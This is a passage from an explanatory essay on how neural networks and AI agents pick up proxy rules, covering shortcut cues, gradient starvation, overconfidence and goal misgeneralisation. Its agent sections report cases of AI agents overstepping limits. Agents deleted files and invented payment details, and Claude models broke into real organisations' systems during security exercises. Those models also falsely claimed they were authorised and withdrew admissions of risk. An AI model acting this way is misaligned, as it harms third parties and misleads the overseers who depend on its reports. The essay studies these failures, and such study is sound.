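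Later in training, once the model gets the ordinary examples right, they contribute little to the gradient, while the misclassified exceptions still contribute nearly their full amount. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every example used at each step, the conflict score falls to about −2 after some 200 steps, then climbs, and becomes positive after roughly 1,400. Until then the model is right on 99% of both the training data and ordinary test data but wrong on every conflict input, so an engineer who stops training at 99% accuracy will deploy a model that follows the proxy rule.

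Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some linear score classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow for ever, but their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution. This is the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. In the two-cue model, any weight on the proxy moves the ordinary examples away from the boundary and the exceptions towards it. The nearest example determines the margin, so the best weight for the proxy is zero, however rare the exceptions are. Without exceptions, the maximum-margin direction is (a, b), and the proxy keeps the larger weight.

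Convergence is extremely slow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the rate as O(1/log t) after t steps. In the example with 1% exceptions, the proxy's weight levels off near 1.15, while the intended cue's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The intended cue's weight would take about five million steps to reach ten times the proxy's, and even then the model could misclassify an input whose proxy is more than ten times as strong as its intended cue. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why it is useful to keep training long after the training error reaches zero, even while the loss on held-out data rises.

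Gradient descent shows a similar preference for large margins in some deep networks. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites a proof by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed the margin growing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

The good outcome in the two-cue model depends on the model having no other way to fit the exceptions, but a large network can memorise them. Suppose each training example also has a private feature of strength 10 that no other example shares, such as a particular arrangement of pixels. The maximum-margin solution can then use the proxy for the ordinary examples and correct each exception through its private feature. If a = 1, b = 2 and ordinary examples are very numerous, the solution follows the proxy on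 new conflict inputs unless there are at least 19 exceptions. With 18, no amount of further training helps. The number of exceptions matters far more than their share of the data, because memorising each one adds to the weight norm.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves a more general version. It compares the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions with the size needed to fit the whole dataset. The maximum-margin classifier must put substantial weight on the proxy if the exceptions need much smaller weights than the whole dataset, and can put only a little weight on it if the two sizes are nearly equal. This plausibly explains how the Waterbirds network could fit every exception and still rely on the background.

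### What a hidden layer changes

In the linear model, each weight grows at a rate that doesn't depend on its current size, but in a network with more than one layer it does. The simplest case is a *deep linear network*, which multiplies several weight matrices with no other operation in between. Its output is a linear function of the input, but its training dynamics are nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for its training and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error.

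Levine gives the formula for two layers trained on squared error. With suitably scaled inputs and starting weights, learning splits into separate patterns of association between input and output. If a pattern has strength s in the data and the network has so far learned an amount a of it, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. The factor a appears because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so when both are tiny almost nothing happens. Take τ = 1 and two patterns with strengths 2 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The network has learned half of the stronger pattern at time 1.9 and half of the weaker at 3.45. At time 2.5 it has 92% of the first and 13% of the second. Smaller starting weights widen the gap.

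The starting values can also reverse the order in which the network learns the patterns. If the weaker pattern starts at 0.1 and the stronger at one millionth, the network has half learned the weaker by time 1.1 and the stronger only by 3.6. So with even one hidden layer, we can't assume that the encoding alone decides which cue the network learns first.

In an open problem published in September 2026, Levine asks how much this affects which of two rules a network learns. The setting is a one-dimensional version of a well-known coin-collecting game. In training, the coin lies at the right-hand end except in a fraction ε of episodes, where it is placed at random. When the coin is at the right-hand end, "move right" and "go to the coin" prescribe the same moves. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The problem is to find the probability,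 over the random starting weights, that the trained network goes right when the coin is somewhere else.

For linear policies, a theorem shows that the encoding, not the starting weights, determines which of two rules the policy follows, as in the two-cue model. The standard theories of infinitely wide networks imply the same result, under their convergence assumptions. For networks of finite width, nobody can yet calculate which rule the network will follow for any ε, including ε = 0, even when the network has only two hidden neurons.

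In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, or how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, or how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a proxy that was right no more often, then made the proxy more available by multiplying it by a larger number. Networks with hidden layers relied on the proxy more than the statistically best classifier did, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. When the proxy was available enough, the networks preferred it even if it was less predictive than the intended cue.

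Linear models showed little of this bias, unlike the two-cue model, because the data differed. Hermann and colleagues' cues were both imperfect and sometimes disagreed, so there was a single best linear score, and making a cue ten times larger only made its best weight ten times smaller. In the two-cue model without exceptions, infinitely many scores fit equally well, and the size of the cues determines which one is learned. Adding a hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity brought the bias back even when the data could have determined the best weighting of the cues. Hermann and colleagues also proved, using several approximations, that very wide two-layer networks have the bias if they use the common ReLU nonlinearity but not if they are linear.

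They repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours served as the two cues. The image network ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was the less predictive cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may partly explain why networks rely on them.

### Gradient starvation

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks from 0.5 for an example on which the model is undecided to 0.007 when m reaches 5. So once a network has learned one cue well enough to classify an example, that example provides almost no gradient for learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones and named this *gradient starvation*.

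*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network trained on two classes with a penalty on large weights, when the two features differ in strength and their learning is slightly coupled.

The two-cue model also shows this effect. With a = 1 and the penalty 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, the intended cue's weight settles at 3.36 without a proxy and at 0.93 with a perfectly predictive proxy with b = 2. The intended cue is equally informative in both cases, but the proxy leaves less error for it to correct.

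Pezeshki and colleagues showed in a small experiment how sharply this can change what a network learns. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lay very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

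They also tested the effect on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that read the digits perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures and in 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training produced a test accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. Colour was easier to learn and more predictive than the digits, so it made sense to prefer it on the training data, but starvation explains why the network learned so little about the digits.

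To check this, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming very confident through one cue. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. When they showed the networks colour without digits, the networks trained with each penalty scored 9.4%, so the new network still used colour. It had also learned the digits, and it was less confident about colour, so the digits could outweigh colour. They chose the settings using the test data, so 68.4% indicates what is possible more than what an engineer would get.

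The penalty works only if the training examples distinguish the cues. In the two-cue model without exceptions, a penalty on the output also pushes the weights along (a, b), so it makes the model less confident without changing the ratio between the weights.

Gradient starvation is useful when the first cue learned is the right one, because it keeps the network from picking up weaker, coincidental cues. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harm when the first cue is the wrong one with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every diagram right, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess.

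### Texture and shape

A well-known example is the preference of image classifiers for texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an image-editing network to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they counted how many matched the shape.

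| Viewer | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On those pictures, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10.0%. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape score to about 81%, so the architecture could learn shape when texture was useless.

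The network trained on repainted pictures also transferred better. It reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary pictures, while the network trained on ordinary pictures reached only 16.4% on repainted ones.

Recent work has cast doubt on the original test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the borrowed textures included colour and pieces of outline, and that they filled the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the texture from the background changed the shape scores, even though the shapes stayed the same.

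Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. On the 6 × 6 grid, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%.

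The two kinds of test measure different things. A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still perform well using shape when texture is missing. The conflict test is the relevant one for predicting what a model does when a proxy contradicts the intended cue, provided that both cues are clearly visible.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people shown the original cue-conflict pictures agreed poorly about which texture they contained. The usual score also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue, since 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a set of cleaner pictures that each showed only one cue, and compared how highly networks ranked the right label. On this measure ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral,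 against 0.77 on the original pictures. Two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

The claim that image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is too strong for ResNet-50 and wrong for some current models. The experiment with repainted pictures is more reliable because it changed the training data and kept the architecture fixed. Burgert and colleagues found a similar dependence on data across fields. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture.

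### Shortcut cues in language models

Language models already know a great deal before fine-tuning, so they might ignore a superficial cue when they can already do the task. Jia and Wu (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on correctly answered questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others.

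When they moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without notes chose it about 12% to 16% of the time. With the notes removed, the first group still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed their reliance on the notes. The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well in training as "reward", so the word itself was not the cause. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

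Jia and Wu also varied how often the note marked the right option, so their experiment closely resembles the two-cue model with exceptions. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time after training with perfectly reliable notes, but only 5.3% of the time after training with notes that were right half the time. On mathematics questions, cue-following rose steeply with reliability, reaching the midpoint of its rise when the notes were right between 86% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. A few exceptions per hundred examples therefore prevented little of the dependence on the note. These models passed through the data only once or twice, and the two-cue model suggests that rare exceptions have little influence that early in training.

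In the mathematics experiment, the models trained with perfect notes also came to depend on them. Their accuracy without notes was 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with half-reliable notes. We would expect this from gradient starvation, but Jia and Wu do not offer a cause, because the two experiments differed in several other ways. They also found that a model fine-tuned on general instructions, with no reward notes, followed a misplaced note 59.7% of the time, so some of the tendency may come from before fine-tuning.

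The cue can also be a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different grammatical pattern for each type of fact. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern. When the same facts appeared in a pattern used for another type of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was no more robust to a change of pattern than the smallest, with 1 billion.

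Agents that use tools can learn cues for their actions as well as their answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful behaviour instead of giving it answers to copy. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical, and all the factual ones carried a tag such as "[REFERENCE]". When the team put a tag of this kind on mathematics questions, the model made unnecessary web searches. One tag raised the rate of these searches by 39.2 percentage points on a set of school problems.

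Tags that suggested programming, placed on the mathematics questions in training, had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions, probably because the agent improved at factual questions during training but made almost no progress in mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever preceded a reward, so a tag is unlikely to become a cue for using a tool if the tool never starts to bring rewards. The meaning of the tag mattered too. When programming tags marked the factual questions, they raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A pretrained model can more easily learn to treat a tag as a cue for searching if the tag already suggests searching than if it suggests code.

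Proxies also affect the reward models that developers use to score answers when training chat systems. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that these models often overfit to answer length and an overly agreeable tone. A language model trained to score well on such a reward model is then trained towards the proxy itself, which is closer to a structural failure than to a tie between two rules.

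The effect is not universal. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with misleading cues in 10% or 90% of the data. Models often, but not always, did worse when more of the data contained misleading cues, and no method was best in every case.

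## Why the model does not notice the ambiguity

A model that follows a proxy rule would be less dangerous if its confidence fell whenever the proxy and the intended cue disagreed, because an engineer could then pass those inputs to a person. The two-cue model shows why ordinary training does not produce this drop in confidence.

Let the intended cue have strength 1 and the proxy strength 2, and suppose that gradient descent has reached the weights (2, 4). For an ordinary positive example, (1, 2), the score is 2 + 8 = 10. For the conflict input (1, −2), it is 2 − 8 = −6. The model turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for the answer +1, so it gives the proxy's answer, −1, a probability of

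1/(1 + e^(−6)) ≈ 0.9975.

Nothing in the training data supports such a high figure. All weights of the form (10 − 2t, t) give the ordinary example a score of 10 and the conflict input a score of 10 − 4t. Gradient descent reaches t = 4. On the conflict input, the model would be almost certain of the intended answer with t = 0, and would give each answer 50% with t = 2.5. These settings all fit the data equally well, but training returns only one, and its weights contain no record of the others.

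That record matters because very different evidence can lead to the same weights. Suppose a second dataset contains thousands of conflict examples, of which the proxy labels 99.75% correctly, and one in 22,000 of its ordinary examples has a wrong label. Training on this dataset until the loss stops falling also gives the weights (2, 4). The probability of 0.9975 then summarises many observations, whereas in the original case it is a guess about a kind of input that never occurred in training. Because the two models are identical, examining their weights or outputs cannot show which dataset produced which model. Checking the model's confidence against held-out data from the original source doesn't help either, because those data contain no conflict inputs.

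In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues found similar false confidence in networks that classified composite pictures of a handwritten digit and a car or truck by relying on the digit. The vehicle was also good evidence, since a GoogLeNet network could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. But when the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, the scores of a network trained on the composites hardly changed, so a vehicle that contradicted the digit did not make the network less confident. Shah and colleagues point out that this could also defeat methods that look for a distribution shift in a model's outputs.

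### Comparing several models

The ambiguity in the two-cue model does not show up as disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained with different random choices. Copies that start with all weights at zero move in the same direction and end up the same. Small random starting weights make little difference. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and training stops when a copy's score on the ordinary example reaches 10, the conflict scores vary around −6 with a standard deviation of only 0.18. The copies all give the proxy's answer, each with a confidence above 99%.

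Larger networks do not always agree in this way. The hundred copies of BERT ranged from 0% to 66.2% accuracy on one type of conflict example, so an engineer who compared their answers would have had a clear warning. An ensemble reveals ambiguity only when random choices in training lead its copies to different rules. If the inductive bias leads them all to the same rule, the ambiguity stays hidden, which is more worrying because the agreement looks reassuring.

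Shah and colleagues tested this on their artificial data and found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest cue. They suggest that, in practice, ensembles improve accuracy by combining several simple but noisy cues, such as colour and texture, and not by adding complex cues such as shape. For the copies to disagree about a complex cue, the training procedure has to make them rely on different features. Morwani and colleagues do this by training each new model on features that earlier ones did not use.

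A *Bayesian average* takes account of all the rules that fit. It averages the predictions of every setting of the weights, and a setting counts for more if it has a higher prior probability and predicted the training data better. Suppose the prior in the two-cue model makes all directions of the weights equally likely, and the weights are large enough for every setting to give confident answers. The ordinary examples exclude half of the directions, leaving a range of 180°. Settings in about 53° of that range follow the intended cue on conflict inputs, and settings in the other 127° follow the proxy. The average therefore gives the proxy's answer a probability of about 0.70 instead of 0.9975, and only conflict examples would change this figure.

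This warning depends on the prior. If the prior favours the proxy rule by a thousand to one, the Bayesian average is about as confident as the single model. A uniform prior over the weights of a large network could favour the proxy this strongly, because simple rules take up so much more of the weight space. Nobody can compute the exact average for a large network anyway, and an approximation that samples only near one solution will miss the others.

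A single model can also give a warning, through lower confidence on a conflict input, but only if its rule happens to give the two cues about equal influence, as with t = 2.5.

### Inputs far from the training data

A model can be highly confident even about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of network, built from linear layers and ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

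A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its class scores are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually enters one outer region and stays there. The scores are then αVx + a, so the gap between the leading class and each of the others grows linearly with α. The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so the leading class's probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

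Two standard precautions do not prevent this. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence. Declining to answer when confidence is low has no effect on these inputs, because the model's confidence on them is high. Changing the architecture can help. Hein and colleagues showed that a network whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples gives every class about the same probability far from those examples, because all the bumps fade to zero there.

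The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied more realistic changes and often found the opposite behaviour. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

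The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several architectures. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They also found that unfamiliar inputs tended to produce representations that lined up poorly with the directions the next layer's weights respond to, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the network's built-in constants, which by themselves gave roughly the cautious prediction.

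Designers can use this drift to make a model abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so drifting towards it favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because they name the likeliest class even when all the probabilities are low.

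The two-cue model, with its weights of (2, 4), shows how both results can be true.

| Input | Score | Probability of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example (1, 2) | 10 | 99.995% |
| Both cues faint (0.05, 0.05) | 0.3 | 57% |
| Cues nearly cancel (1, −0.45) | 0.2 | 55% |
| The same input, 50 times larger (50, −22.5) | 10 | 99.995% |
| Conflict input (1, −2) | −6 | 99.75% |

Kang and colleagues mostly studied shifts that weaken the signal, like the faint cues in the second row, while Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns shifts that magnify it. A conflict input does neither, because both of its cues are present at full strength and only their combination is new. A photograph of a duck in a meadow contains ordinary grass, so there is no obvious reason for a network that relies on the background to become less confident.

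One exception that Kang and colleagues report fits this explanation. When they blurred the photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages, its predictions moved towards the cautious constant. When they added speckled noise instead, the internal signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. They suggest that the network may have learned uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. Inputs designed to fool a network also produced stronger signals and less cautious outputs. Networks therefore tend to be cautious far from the training data, but may lose that caution when a new input contains the proxy cue.

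### Agents that guess

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They face ambiguity in their instructions as well as in their training data. Unlike an image classifier, they can often investigate or ask a question before acting.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer for *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. The benchmark has 90 tasks on simulated desktops. Thirty have harmless instructions but harmful content, such as a request to post a file that contains a threatening message. Another thirty have ambiguous instructions, and the last thirty ask for something contradictory or impossible. A language model judged whether each agent showed blind goal-directedness and whether it completed the undesired action. On a sample of 48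 runs, the judge agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time.

Across nine models, the average rate of blind goal-directedness was 80.8%. The table gives the results for the ambiguous tasks alone.

| Model | Blindly goal-directed | Undesired action completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 56.6% |
| o4-mini | 76.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 20.0% |
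| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Average | 74.0% | 42.6% |

In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and the script they chose deleted all the files. In other tasks, agents invented email addresses or amounts of money to transfer. The two smallest models, Qwen and Llama, completed few undesired actions, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to limited ability, since these models showed blind goal-directedness as often as stronger models did.

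The researchers refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The effect of changing the instructions is more informative. When the researchers prompted the agents to consider the context and reflect before each step, the overall rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. These models could therefore detect many of the problems but did not do so by default. Detecting a problem did not always lead a model to avoid it. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions the user had requested were insecure and recommended safer ones, but then set the insecure ones anyway.

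In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of ambiguity by changing only the wording of each task. They created 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each, varying in clarity. They then ran five combinations of language model and agent software without requiring human approval for any action.

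When the instruction named its target exactly, agents affected a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", they did so in 75.1%. Some increase was inevitable, because several objects matched the vague description and a guess would often be wrong. More tellingly, agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with these descriptions, compared with 70.9% when the target was clear. Signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible lowered the share of runs with an action only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%.

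Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, so they were at least partly sensitive to the ambiguity. But the overall rate of asking ranged from 1.7% of runs with DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own agent software. The rate also depended heavily on the software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with its maker's software and in 10.5% with another program. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the first program offers an explicit way to put a question to the user. *AmbiBench* (2026) also found that the ability to ask matters for agents that operate phones. One agent that could not ask completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous ones. Agents with weaker basic skills did better on the ambiguous tasks if they could interact with the user.

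Running the same agent several times resembles training an ensemble. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent given an ambiguous instruction may follow different reasonable strategies on different runs, only some of which give the expected result. Clarifying the instructions beforehand made the agents succeed more consistently. Differences between runs can therefore reveal an ambiguous instruction, but an agent that makes the same guess every time will appear reliable.

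### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

An agent's situation can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and assessed the models' behaviour in more detail. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

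Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, since the models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. It now considers that account too generous, because the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, investigators showed each piece of evidence the model had received to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The corresponding figures for a second model were 66% and 31%, but these cover only the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

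Part of this gap is reasonable. A model that has read that it is in a simulation has grounds to interpret doubtful signs as part of one, and the separate copies lacked that information. Other results are harder to excuse. The investigators paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at different points and asked the model whether its actions could have real effects. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The share then fell to between about 5% and 25%, and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown stronger. It settled at around 30% near the end of the run. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and was asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

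Doubt did not reliably make the model cautious either. At one point, adding evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue.

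The other two incidents show that a model can recognise a real system and still treat it as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, although it always conceded that nobody had granted it when asked who had. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated other organisations' machines as part of the exercise, after trying repeatedly to abandon the task. These findings come from a handful of long runs, and language models did much of the grading.

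One of Anthropic's hypotheses is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations, though it did not establish a single cause in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model correctly believed the environment was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. But this behaviour became rarer during training, so the rewards did not clearly encourage it.

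There is better evidence that some missing training made the problem worse. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had removed a few environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In an experiment, Anthropic later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such environments. Biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged about 2.8 in the resulting model and 4.1 in the released one. Anthropic concludes that removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

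This improvement is compatible with the hypothesis about simulations. In a simulated environment, the rule "treat this as a simulation" is never wrong, so training there provides no evidence against it. Such training can still teach a model to stop when a task is impossible, whether or not its surroundings are real.

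## When the thing left ambiguous is a goal

Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous, just as it can a classifier's choice of cue. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct.

Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate this with an assistant that books flights after studying a traveller's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 if so, 0 if not), then picks the highest score. The traveller's real preferences are

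−price − 5 × stops − 3 × night,

but the assistant has learned

price − 5 × stops + 2 × night.

The first six rows of the table show the two past choices in their example. The last two rows add a new choice.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Traveller's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, taken | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
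| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, taken | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New option | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New option | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas explain the past choices, because the traveller took the only non-stop flight each time. When both new flights are non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight. It can still compare flights well, and every example it learned from was correct.

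An agent that pursues the wrong goal behaves differently from one that has lost its skill. When Rohin Shah's team turned a navigating agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a faulty reward, which lets an agent score highly by doing something its designers did not want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in the new setting even by the reward used in training.

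The distinction affects which remedies will help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence. But if it misjudges which results are good, better predictions would also make it more effective at bringing about the wrong ones.

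### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations. They used simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorising a few layouts. Unless they state otherwise, their agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

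Such an agent still collects some coins by accident. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. However, when Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, the agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

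When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more exceptions helped further. A few exceptions per hundred changed little for Jia and Wu's language models, but the game agents saw more exceptions in total (2% of 100,000 levels is about 2,000) and trained for much longer. Both differences should favour the intended rule.

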